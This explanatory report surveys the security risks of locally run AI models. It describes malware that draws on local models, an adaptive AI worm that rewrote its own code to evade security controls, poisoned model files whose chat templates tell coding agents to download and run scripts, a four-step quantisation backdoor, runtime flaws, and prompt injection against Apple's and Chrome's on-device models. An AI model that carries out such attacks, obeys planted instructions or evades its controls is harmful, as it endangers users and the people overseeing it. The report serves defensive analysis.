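A cloud provider can shut down a faulty model for everyone, but the publisher of an open-weight model can delete only its own copy. O'Brien and colleagues cite a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model after its public release.

In one early case, someone trained a model on posts from /pol/, a section of the website 4chan known for hateful content, and published it on Hugging Face. According to Sokhansanj, Hugging Face soon took the model down, but people could still download it elsewhere. The removal may have reduced casual use by making the model harder to find, but it had no effect on existing copies.

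Publishing a safer version doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old one. The old model may even become more useful over time. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent when given tools and a lasting memory, which people can build long after its release.

A publisher should therefore test what a model can do with its refusals removed and with the best available tools. Hossain and colleagues warn that developers often test only the original model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. A cloud provider can start with a few customers and expand access as it learns more, but a publisher loses that option once it releases the weights.

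Some model publishers rely on licences that forbid harmful uses. Sokhansanj doubts that courts would enforce these licences, partly because copyright may not cover model weights. A publisher would also have to find out who had broken the licence. The usual penalty is to cut off the user's access to a cloud service, which would not stop someone from running a downloaded copy.

A vendor can update a model it shipped, but a device that stays offline will keep the old version, and a device that its manufacturer no longer supports may keep it too.

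### Agents that nobody else is watching

Agents need closer supervision than chatbots because an agent's mistake might delete a folder or send a private document to the wrong person, while a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. But an agent running locally may get less supervision than one in the cloud.

A cloud provider can inspect each tool call, look for signs of prompt injection and stop the agent. It may also notice that many customers' agents are making the same mistake and fix the cause for all of them. When an agent runs entirely on a laptop, the record of its actions may exist only on that laptop, and an agent with enough permissions could delete it along with the other files. If the user leaves a long task running overnight, a problem may go unnoticed until morning.

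Such problems are quite likely with today's local models. In the tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues described earlier, even the better of two local models on a desktop computer failed more than 60% of the command-line tasks. Many failures are harmless because the agent doesn't finish the task. Others could cause damage, especially if the agent treats a failed step as successful and continues.

If the agent uses the internet, some outside companies can still observe it. An email provider may notice a sudden burst of messages, and a bank may block an unusual payment. But each sees only a small part of the agent's activity, and neither can see a mistake that affects only local files.

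The user can restore some of the protection by keeping backups, giving the agent access to only the folders it needs and requiring approval before it deletes or sends anything. These measures work as well on a laptop as in a data centre, but the user has to set them up. (The section on employers and device makers discusses how an organisation can require them.)

### Proposals for governing local AI

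Sokhansanj argues that current AI rules and safeguards wrongly assume that an identifiable company will run each model in a data centre. Enforcing the same rules on local models would require authorities to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of people's rights. The paper proposes six measures that rely mainly on voluntary cooperation, and acknowledges the obstacles to each.

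The first is a set of voluntary standards for labelling AI-generated content and showing who made it. Journalists and other professional groups could develop standards for their own work. These would help honest authors prove where their work came from, but a person who wants to deceive others could leave the label out or use AI to remove it.

Sokhansanj also proposes "ethical runtime environments", optional software layers that check a model for tampering and enforce limits chosen by the user. A parent could restrict what a child's chatbot discusses, for example, and a researcher could keep a log of sensitive experiments. The software might slow the model down or be hard to use. More fundamentally, the user can switch it off, so it protects people from a faulty model but not from a malicious user. A parent's settings would need a password or similar lock that the child couldn't get around.

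A third proposal is to monitor public open-source projects for signs of dangerous work. Their code, training data and discussions are often visible, so software could flag risky projects early. Developers may see this as surveillance, and some may move their work to private channels. Monitoring also wouldn't detect someone who modifies a model at home and never publishes the result.

Another proposal, "polycentric governance", would share responsibility for making the rules among many bodies, including regulators, professional associations and sites that host models. The political economist Elinor Ostrom applied this idea to climate change. Each body could try its own rules and copy what works elsewhere. But coordination would take a lot of resources, and people could seek out the body with the weakest rules.

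Sokhansanj also wants the communities affected by AI to take part in these decisions. One example to follow is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal agencies must complete before they deploy certain AI systems. That works for a government agency with a defined project, but it is hard to see who would complete an assessment for millions of private users.

The final proposal is a legal "safe harbour" that would protect developers and users from some liability if they took reasonable precautions. Ohio has a similar law for organisations that suffer data breaches despite good security. Critics of such laws say they can give powerful companies immunity without improving protection for consumers. For an AI safe harbour, someone would also have to decide which precautions are good enough, and the companies it protects might gain too much influence over that decision.

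This proposal may have the most practical effect of the six because it gives app developers and model publishers a reason to include safeguards by default. Many ordinary users would probably leave them on. But someone who intends to cause harm and expects to remain anonymous has little reason to care about protection from a lawsuit.

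## What can people do with a model that nobody monitors?

The best-documented harm from unmonitored models is child sexual abuse imagery, which offenders make with image models on ordinary computers. Researchers have built laboratory prototypes of ransomware that gets its code from a downloaded model, and of a worm that can run a model on the graphics cards it takes over. Whether AI agents could copy themselves from one phone or home computer to the next is still conjecture. NPUs have played little part in any of this so far.

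### Abuse imagery made offline

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. About 65% of these AI-generated videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

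The latest figures cover only still images. Analysts found 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That comparison somewhat exaggerates the trend because 2025 was a low year for still images. The total for images and videos together rose by 14% in 2025, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them images. The number of images must then have fallen by about a third in 2025. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600 images, 2.8 times the 2025 figure and 1.8 times the 2024 figure.

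AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. In 2025 it received 491 reports that contained realistic AI-generated material, up from 193 in 2024 (IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026)). The 491 reports equal about 0.16% of the 312,030 reports of abuse imagery it confirmed that year (Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026)), though one report can contain many images.

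None of these counts records where the model ran. The evidence for local use comes from offenders' forums, which IWF analysts monitor. IWF concludes that open models remain offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline and nobody moderates the prompts. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services, for fear that the police could trace them.

Offenders also share small add-on files that adapt an image model to a particular child or kind of abuse. In December 2025, one dark-web forum offered 202 such files, some trained on pictures of known victims. According to the IWF, an ordinary laptop or desktop computer is enough to make one. The IWF does not specify the processor, but it is most likely a GPU, since downloaded models rarely have the software to use an NPU.

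Synthetic images can still harm real people. Offenders have trained models on pictures of the abuse that a woman whom the IWF calls Olivia suffered between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties. Anyone with these models can keep making new pictures of her. Police also lose time working out whether the child in an image exists and needs help.

Police cases provide less evidence about local models than the forums do. In 2024 a British court convicted Hugh Nelson, who had turned ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images and sold them online. He used a computer program with a built-in AI function, but the IWF's account does not specify whether that function ran on his own computer. In February 2025, Europol supported police from 19 countries in Operation Cumberland, which identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. The suspects belonged to a group that distributed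 material made entirely with AI. Someone who makes images offline and keeps them leaves almost none of the messages and payment records that selling and distributing them would create.

Cloud services can produce such images too, and a provider's ability to see prompts prevents harm only if the provider acts on what it sees. In January 2026 an offender posted 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok Imagine, an image generator that runs on xAI's servers. Three met the UK's legal threshold for abuse material, though the IWF could not verify which tool had made them. The IWF also cites a newspaper report of a study which found that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images, of adults and children, in 11 days.

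### Fake intimate images and fraud

"Nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, they made 420 reports about images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may come from ordinary photo editing.

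Surveys suggest that the problem is far larger than reported cases indicate. A study of 11 countries by UNICEF, ECPAT and Interpol, cited by the IWF, found that pictures of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The people responsible often have no special skills. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging app Telegram spread thousands of deepfakes involving more than 200 schools and universities, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

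These figures do not show how many of the images came from a local model. Someone who uses a nudify app may not know whether a server or the phone generated the image.

Fraud is even harder to link to local models. Infosecurity Magazine describes several crimes that involved Claude, which runs on servers. North Korean operatives used it to invent identities, pass technical interviews and obtain remote jobs at technology companies. Another criminal used it to make tactical decisions during an extortion campaign and to write the ransom demands. A local model could write many of the same messages, perhaps less well, but no provider would have logs that could reveal the scheme. The victim of a well-written fraudulent email usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether a person did.

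### Malware that gets its code from a local model

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the "first known AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock contains prompts instead of the finished code that ransomware normally uses for this. It sends the prompts to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, and then runs the scripts that the model writes. These scripts can search the victim's files, copy some of them out and encrypt them, according to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*.

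The ransomware ESET had found was an academic prototype. Researchers at New York University had built it under the name Ransomware 3.0 and uploaded it themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Nobody had used it in a real attack, according to the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025).

PromptLock would not work on most computers as they are. SecurityWeek points out that Ollama would have to be running on the victim's system, and that gpt-oss-20b needs more resources than a typical computer has. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 11 gigabytes, most of a 16-gigabyte laptop's memory. ESET saw the malware send its requests over the local network, so the model could also run on another machine, such as a server with a GPU. The published accounts do not mention an NPU.

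The security company SonicWall was still studying PromptLock about a year after its discovery. Dongaonkar, in *AI Meets Ransomware*, explains that the malware's behaviour depends on code the model generates during the attack. This code can differ each time, so a scanner that looks for known malicious code may miss it. However, the prompts inside PromptLock are fixed text, which a scanner could look for.

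### What defenders lose and what they can still see

Malware often contacts a server run by the attacker at intervals for instructions, and defenders can notice the pattern, block the address or have the server shut down. If the malware depends on a cloud model, the provider may also find the prompts in its logs and close the account. Malware that uses a model on the victim's machine can get its instructions from that model without contacting the attacker's server or a cloud provider, although it still has to send any stolen files somewhere.

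Defenders can still watch what the malware does. Encrypting thousands of files in a few minutes looks suspicious whether a person or a model wrote the code. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* recommends treating inference runtimes as critical assets, restricting access to them and to files, and watching for unusual scripts.

Running the model also takes up gigabytes of memory and keeps a processor busy, which is a warning sign on a computer whose owner has not opened an AI app. This sign will become less useful as more ordinary programs run models in the background.

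### Using the model that came with the computer

An attacker could use a model already on the victim's system instead of installing a large one. Security specialists use the term "living off the land" for attacks that rely on legitimate tools found on the victim's system, which attract less attention than new software. In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, extended the idea to language models. They built a proof of concept and proposed ways to detect such attacks.

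The security company Dreadnode built another prototype, LOLMIL, that uses a computer's own language model to hack that computer without a control server. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in issue 432 of his newsletter *Import AI* that the prototype worked with some help, but he does not say whether the model ran on an NPU.

This prototype is the most relevant to NPUs because Copilot+ PCs can come with a suitable model. In Microsoft's *How to Build On-Device AI Apps on Copilot+ PCs*, a developer describes finding Phi Silica, one of Microsoft's small language models, already on the machine. The model ran on the NPU without an account key or a cloud service. An attacker whose malware worked with this model on one computer might therefore expect it to work on many others.

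But Phi Silica is small, and small models make many mistakes in tasks with several steps. Microsoft could also restrict which programs may use it, or replace it in an update. Clark hopes that prototypes like Dreadnode's will push developers to isolate on-device models from other software before criminals adopt the idea.

### A worm that runs on other people's graphics cards

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. The WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, but it relied on a fixed set of flaws, so patching those flaws stopped it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine it reaches.

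The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached a seventh generation. The paper gives the share of the network that the worm controlled as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities gives the higher figure.

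The model was an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, running on a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. In earlier evaluations, researchers had judged models that fit on one GPU too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues improved their model's performance with software that kept notes for it, rejected plans that had already failed and supplied technical information when needed. The worm also read public security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. The team has withheld important details of the software, so their result shows what experts can do with such a model. A novice with the same download would probably achieve much less.

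The test also favoured the worm, because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had active defences. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the main runs used a shared pool of GPUs to stand in for stolen ones. The headline figures therefore do not come from a worm that had captured all its own computing power. In a separate test, the worm tried to install the model on a GPU machine it had taken over, and succeeded in 68.8% of attempts. The researchers deliberately did nothing to hide the worm, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of stealth.

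A provider's refusals and rate limits cannot stop this worm, because it doesn't use a provider. Disconnecting all the infected machines that have a GPU would leave the rest without a model, because they send their queries to those machines. Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm is therefore too strong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that older defences also still work. An organisation can patch flaws, cancel stolen passwords, isolate infected machines and divide its network so that each machine can reach only the others it needs.

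Sometimes the worm rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machine it was running on. The researchers had put their containment measures in the host system, outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them. Similarly, an agent with administrator rights on a person's own computer may be able to switch off a safeguard on that machine.

### Could agents spread across phones and home computers?

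Guan and colleagues built their worm to spread, so their experiment does not show that a model would try to copy itself on its own initiative. Their test network also included no phones.

Memory is the main obstacle on consumer devices. The researchers do not name their model or give its size, so it is unclear whether the model would fit on a gaming card with 24 or 32 gigabytes. It almost certainly would not fit on a phone if it needed close to the 80 gigabytes available. A phone might still run the worm's lightweight part and send queries to a larger machine, but defenders could detect and block that traffic. Phone operating systems also isolate each app, so the worm would first have to escape that isolation.

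Copying the model also takes time. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the 11 gigabytes of gpt-oss-20b would take about 15 minutes, and the 63 gigabytes of gpt-oss-120b about 84 minutes. An ordinary worm is small enough to copy in seconds. Once installed, the model would take memory from the owner's programs, make a laptop hot and stop whenever the owner closed the lid. Clark likewise expects that self-copying AI malware would have to live parasitically on its hosts because models are so large.

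The worm's creators warn in their summary on CleverHans that such malware will have more computing power available as more consumer devices run language models. They are right about the trend, at least for computers with good graphics cards. If models that fit on a gaming card stay only about a year behind the frontier, a model as capable as the one in the experiment should soon fit on such a card. Phones and cheap laptops will probably add much less computing power while memory is expensive, even if nearly all of them have an NPU.

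### What local models add to the alternatives

Someone who used a local model to do harm might have done the same thing another way, so the model did not necessarily cause the harm. The marginal risk is the additional harm that happens because local models are available. The table lists the main alternatives for each case.

| Use | Evidence | Where the model ran | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
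| Child abuse imagery | Widespread harm | Personal computers, probably on GPUs, and some servers | Cloud image generators |
| Fake intimate images | Widespread harm | Mostly unknown | Nudify services, photo editing |
| Job fraud and extortion | Documented with Claude | Servers | Stolen accounts, human writers |
| PromptLock | Prototype | A machine running Ollama, processor not stated | Ordinary ransomware |
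| LOLMIL | Prototype | The victim's computer, processor not stated | Malware with a control server |
| Adaptive worm | Prototype | Data-centre GPUs | Ordinary worms, human hackers |
| Agents spreading across phones | Conjecture | Nowhere yet | |

The marginal risk is probably highest for abuse imagery. Offenders say they avoid cloud services because those services keep records, so without local models many of them would presumably make less of it or get caught more often. Offenders can also train a local model on images of a particular child, which a well-run cloud service would not allow. The Grok case suggests the difference is smaller where a cloud provider's safeguards are poor.

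A local model helps fraudsters more by keeping their activity secret than by improving their work. Cloud models already write better, and criminals who do not want to open an account can use someone else's. Moore's experiment with fake keys showed that thieves may try a leaked cloud key within hours. But a provider can close a stolen account and study its logs, so a criminal who expects to operate for a long time may accept a weaker local model to reduce the chance of discovery.

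Ordinary ransomware already works without a language model, so PromptLock's method adds little for now, and the memory it needs is a disadvantage. The adaptive worm could add more. Skilled hackers can tailor an attack to one target, but their time is expensive. Older worms spread with little effort but attack every machine in the same few ways. A worm that tailors its attacks at almost no extra cost per machine would threaten many small organisations that are not worth a hacker's time today.

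People usually judge a model's access to dangerous knowledge by comparing it with a search engine. A local model may contain no information that isn't already on the web, but it can explain a difficult text and answer follow-up questions, and using it leaves no search history with a company. This helps least when the person mainly lacks laboratory skill or money.

### Why the known cases are an undercount

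Most known misuse of language models comes from cloud services because providers keep logs and sometimes publish what they find. Suppose 1,000 people misuse cloud models and another 1,000 misuse local ones. If investigators discover 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, they will know of 200 cloud cases and 10 local ones, and cloud misuse will seem 20 times as common. These rates are invented, but some gap is unavoidable as long as nobody logs local use.

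How much harm goes undetected depends on the type of harm. A company whose files are encrypted knows that it was attacked, even if it never learns that a model wrote the code. Nobody may learn of abuse images that stay on the computer where an offender made them. IWF says that it cannot see models and images on offline devices or in encrypted exchanges between individuals. Its analysts also label an image as AI-generated only when the source or the file's metadata indicates it. As the images become more realistic, more of them may be counted as photographs.

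The IWF's count can also rise when offenders are not making more material. Its analysts search for material as well as acting on reports, so the figures depend partly on where they look and whether they come across a large collection. Seized computers could give a better picture, since the model files and the finished images may be on the same disk. But the police mostly examine the computers of people they already suspect, and they are more likely to suspect someone who has shared images than someone who has kept them private.

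## How can a local model and its software be attacked?

An attacker can also target someone who runs a local model by tampering with the model file, exploiting a flaw in the runtime that loads it, reaching the model over a network, or planting instructions in the text it reads. Cloud models have similar weaknesses, and some are more serious there because many people share one server. But a cloud provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, whereas a fix for local software protects only those who install it.

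### Programs hidden in a model file

People who use llama.cpp or Ollama usually download a model as a single GGUF file. It contains the weights, a header that describes them, and a chat template, which is a short script that puts each conversation into the model's input format. The weights are only numbers, but an attacker can hide a program or an instruction in the rest of the file.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models. Two, from an account called Mir2k, contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The trojan was placed after the last of the weights, where runtimes stop reading, so the models worked normally. On 26 November the account changed the chat templates so that the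 models began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it.

The other three models contained no trojan. Their templates contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user's message included the words "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). An agent with access to the command line could download and run the script without the user copying anything.

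The accounts advertised all five models as "uncensored". People who want a model without refusals are an easy target because the original developer doesn't publish one, so they often have to get it from a stranger.

Users had downloaded the models 2,428 times by 27 November. The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is misleading because it is a count of downloads, and the number of infected computers is probably much lower. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction to start it, and later users still had to run the command themselves. The other three models were dangerous only to people who used them with an agent.

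Other file formats don't remove the problem. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, the Hong Kong journalist 黃 cites a warning from Spectrum Security about safetensors, a format that doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file. Models in that format still rely on a separate configuration file for the chat template, and an attacker can poison that file instead.

Loading a model can be enough to run an attacker's code. People download Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, about seven million times a month. It has a safeguard that should stop it from running unreviewed code in a model repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three ways around the safeguard that the security company Zafran found. In one, the library checked a model's settings and then requested them again about 0.3 seconds later, so an attacker who changed them in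 between could get code past the check.

### Models that misbehave only after quantisation

A scan for hidden programs can't show whether a model's weights are safe. Testing the model's answers may not either, if the tester uses the full-precision version and users run a quantised one.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that behaved well at full precision and badly once quantised for GGUF. The attack works because quantisation rounds many different numbers to the same stored value. If the stored values are multiples of 0.1, for example, then 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3. An attacker can change a weight from one to the other without affecting the quantised model, and a model has billions of weights to adjust this way.

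The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code.
2. The attacker trains it again to behave well, but lets each weight move only within a range that will probably round to the same stored value.
3. The attacker publishes the full-precision model, which passes ordinary tests.
4. An innocent volunteer quantises it and uploads the smaller file, in which the bad behaviour returns.

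Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on simple rounding. The common GGUF formats choose one scale for each small group of weights, so changing one weight can affect how its neighbours round. An attacker therefore can't calculate the exact range within which each weight can change without altering the rounded result. Egashira and colleagues estimated these ranges from the rounding errors. The estimates were accurate enough for the attack to work on three models and nine GGUF formats.

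The quantised and full-precision versions differed by 88.7 percentage points in how often they wrote insecure code. The difference was 85 points when the attack made the model insert chosen content into its answers, and 30.1 points when it made the model refuse harmless requests. One published model could target all nine formats at once, so the attacker didn't have to guess which one a volunteer would use.

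This is a laboratory result, and the attacker still has to persuade people to use the model. But it shows that a good safety test result for the original model is weak evidence that the smaller file someone else made from it is safe. A matching checksum doesn't help, because it only confirms that the download is identical to the uploaded file, and the volunteer unknowingly uploaded the bad version.

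Ordinary quantisation can also weaken refusals without any attacker. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, which affects some behaviours more than others. The coarse 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B that Hao and colleagues tested lost almost all its ability to solve school mathematics problems, though its predictions of ordinary text got only moderately worse. Refusals could deteriorate just as unevenly. The loss probably depends on the model, the number of bits and the quantisation method, so a refusal rate measured at 16 bits shouldn't be quoted for a 4-bit copy. Developers should test the exact quantised file they ship, checking for harmful requests it now answers and harmless ones it now refuses.

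A cloud provider may quantise its models too, but it can test the version it runs. With a downloaded model, the developer, the volunteer and the user may each assume that somebody else has tested the quantised version.

### Flaws in llama.cpp

A runtime has to read a large, complicated model file that may come from a stranger. The runtime llama.cpp is written in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand, so a small coding mistake can let a bad file overwrite part of the program's memory.

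For example, llama.cpp had a flaw in how it loaded a model's vocabulary. Before copying a token's text into memory, the program checked whether there was room for it. OSV's *llama.cpp Vulnerable to Buffer Overflow via Malicious GGUF Model* explains that the check converted the text's length into a type of 32-bit number that can't go much above 2 billion. A length of 3 billion would become about −1.3 billion and pass the check. The program would then copy the text over whatever came next in memory, which might let the attacker run code.

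At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, researchers at the security company Cyera presented ten more flaws. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe three places where an attacker could get in:

- **The model file.** The header gives the size and number of the tables of weights. If the runtime trusts those figures without checking them against the file, it can read or write outside the memory it has set aside. A saved conversation from an untrusted source could cause a similar overflow.
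- **Requests to a server.** Llama.cpp includes a server that other programs can query over a network, by default without a password. An optional setting unloads the model when nobody is using it. If a request arrives at the wrong moment, the server may go on using memory that it has already released, and an attacker can try to fill that memory with other data.
- **Android apps.** Many apps copied a sample from llama.cpp that let one part of the app release the model while another was still using it. An attacker who could influence the app's prompts might exploit this to run code with the app's own permissions and read its private files.

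The server attack is not yet a complete break-in. Tokarev and Itach got their own data where they needed it in about 1 of 100 attempts, and would have needed two more steps to run code. The server is vulnerable to this attack over a network only if its owner has turned on the unloading feature. The Android attack went further, but Android still prevented the hijacked app from simply running system commands.

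Five of the ten flaws, including both server flaws, remained unpatched when Tokarev and Itach last checked on 1 June 2026. They had reported the first problem in July 2025. The maintainers closed several of the reports without a fix, so the researchers published their own patches. The maintainers may have fixed some of the flaws since 1 June.

Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), a message to a public security mailing list, describes further flaws in how llama.cpp reads GGUF files, though these are one reporter's claims. In November 2026, a critical flaw in an optional component that lets llama.cpp use several machines became public. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), an attacker could crash the component or run code without a password.

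These flaws affect more people than llama.cpp's direct users, because LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and many phone apps depend on the same code. However, a particular app may not use the vulnerable part. An app that only runs a model for its owner doesn't need the server, for example. (The next section covers flaws in the chip and its drivers.)

Cloud software also has bugs, which can expose one customer's data to another. Brachfeld (2026), in *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, reports that University of Maryland researchers found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that serve models to many users at once. In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. The developers have confirmed ten of the 16. This kind of leak between users can't happen when a model runs on a laptop with only one user.

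### Model servers open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner can change one setting to use it from a phone or another computer, but this may also expose it to the whole internet. Ollama doesn't ask for a password, so anyone who finds the address can use the model.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for exposed Ollama hosts for 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*). Slightly more than 30% were in China (The Hacker News, 2026).

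Far fewer hosts are open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Some home computers may also appear several times in the total, because internet providers often change their customers' addresses. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025, which is a better guide to how many an attacker could reach at once.

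An open server lets strangers generate spam or other text at the owner's expense. If the server is connected to private documents, strangers may also be able to ask about those. If it can use tools, they might get it to take actions or send requests to websites, and those requests would seem to come from the owner's home.

SentinelLABS treats tool use as the most serious risk and reports that 48% of the hosts had it. That figure probably overstates the danger because it is based on the abilities each host advertises, and a model that can call tools poses this risk only if someone has connected one. At least 201 hosts used standard instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards, but the scan could detect only some of these.

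The exposed machines also had a lot of software in common. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of them and is among the nine formats that Egashira and colleagues attacked. A flaw in how runtimes handle that format could therefore affect many machines at once, even though thousands of unrelated people own them.

In 2026, Cyera disclosed Bleeding Llama, a flaw that let attackers steal data from the memory of an open Ollama server. An attacker could upload a model file whose stated size was larger than its real size. When Ollama tried to quantise the missing part, it read whatever came next in the computer's memory and saved it in the new model, which the attacker could then send to their own server. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that the stolen memory could include passwords for other services and other users'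 conversations. This undermines the privacy advantage of running a model locally, because a stranger could read prompts that had never gone to a cloud provider.

The Hacker News puts the number of affected servers at over 300,000. This is hard to reconcile with the daily count of 21,100, and the article gives no method for the larger figure. Either way, a laptop with Ollama's default setting wasn't open to this attack from the internet.

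A cloud company can shut down a badly configured server it hosts, but nobody has the same power over a computer in someone's home. SentinelLABS also couldn't identify the type of network for up to 19% of the hosts, which makes it harder to warn their owners.

### Instructions that hijack Apple's model

A model can be hijacked even if its file and runtime have no flaws. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a document, message or web page, and the model takes that text as an instruction. An app that asks a local model to summarise an email, for example, has to give it text written by someone else.

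Researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, attacked the model that Apple ships with its devices. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that they got past both the model's own refusals and the filters around it, and made it produce output of their choice in 76% of tests with 100 random prompts.

An attacker who has a model's weights can develop a malicious prompt in private. They can use the weights to calculate how each small change to the prompt affects the likelihood of a particular answer, and improve the prompt step by step instead of guessing. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so a prompt that works on the attacker's computer will probably work on other people's devices.

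Apple's model only partly fits this explanation. As far as RSAC could tell, users and apps can't read its weights and have to go through Apple's interface. (The section on employers and device makers covers the theft of weights.) But an attacker can buy the same kind of iPhone and practise on the same model. A small model may also be easier to fool. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* says the attacks exploited Apple's use of local models that are weaker than its cloud models.

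The possible damage depends on the app. A hijacked model in a note-taking app might write a misleading summary, but a model that can change health records could do more harm. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people used vulnerable apps. The estimate is very rough because it was based only on the number of reviews and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. RSAC found no sign that criminals had used the attack.

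RSAC told Apple about the problem on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which were available by the time RSAC published its findings. Cloud models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, but a provider can change a filter on its servers without waiting for people to update their devices.

### A model that any website can use

Google's Chrome browser installs a model called Gemini Nano on computers that can run it, and websites can send prompts to the model through the Prompt API. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, a study from November 2026, reports that the model takes up 4.27 gigabytes and that any HTTPS site can run it. Chrome doesn't ask the user for permission, show that the model is running, or limit how often a site can use it. The HTTPS requirement offers little protection because almost all websites, including fraudulent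 ones, now use HTTPS.

The download had already caused complaints. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* reports that on 24 April 2026 Chrome installed the model without being asked, in the same idle period as a security update. Chrome also registered several smaller models, including some that check text for safety, so the model runs with some filters.

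Google has since answered some of the complaints. In May, a Chrome executive said that on-device AI was central to the company's developer and security strategy and that the model processed data locally. Digital Trends' *Google quietly rewrote Chrome’s AI documentation* reports that Google expanded its documentation in the summer. Chrome downloads the model only if the computer has suitable hardware, about 20 gigabytes of free disk space and an unmetered connection. Users can remove it by turning off "On-device AI" in the settings, but deleting the files by hand doesn't stop Chrome from downloading them again. Employers can control the feature by policy.

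This documentation explains how to keep the model off a computer, but not how to choose which websites may use it, so it doesn't contradict TrendAI's findings. The behaviour TrendAI describes also seems to conflict with Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, which call for "obvious indications that model output is being used".

Running the model gives a website answers to the text it supplies, but doesn't in itself give it access to the user's files or other tabs. The more likely abuse is that a site uses visitors' computers to write spam or do other unrelated work. Each visitor would lose some battery life and speed, and no AI provider would see the prompts. If the site used a cloud model, it would have to pay for the answers, and the provider could close its account.

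Some of this risk isn't new, because websites can already run ordinary code in a visitor's browser without asking. But a browser can ask for the user's permission before it lets a site use a local model. Opera released a preview in October 2026 that also lets websites use local models, and *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop* (Vargas, 2026) reports that users control access for each site. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposes Google's interface, according to TWiT.

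### Who fixes a flaw, and who installs the fix?

The time that users remain exposed after someone reports a flaw is roughly

time to write the fix + time for apps to include it + time for users to install it.

A cloud provider controls all three for its own service. With a downloaded model, the runtime's maintainers, the app's developer and the user may each be responsible for one.

| Weakness | Who had to fix it | Time from report to fix | What users had to do |
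|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF flaws in llama.cpp, 2024 | Volunteer and company developers of llama.cpp | 6 days | Update llama.cpp or any app that includes it |
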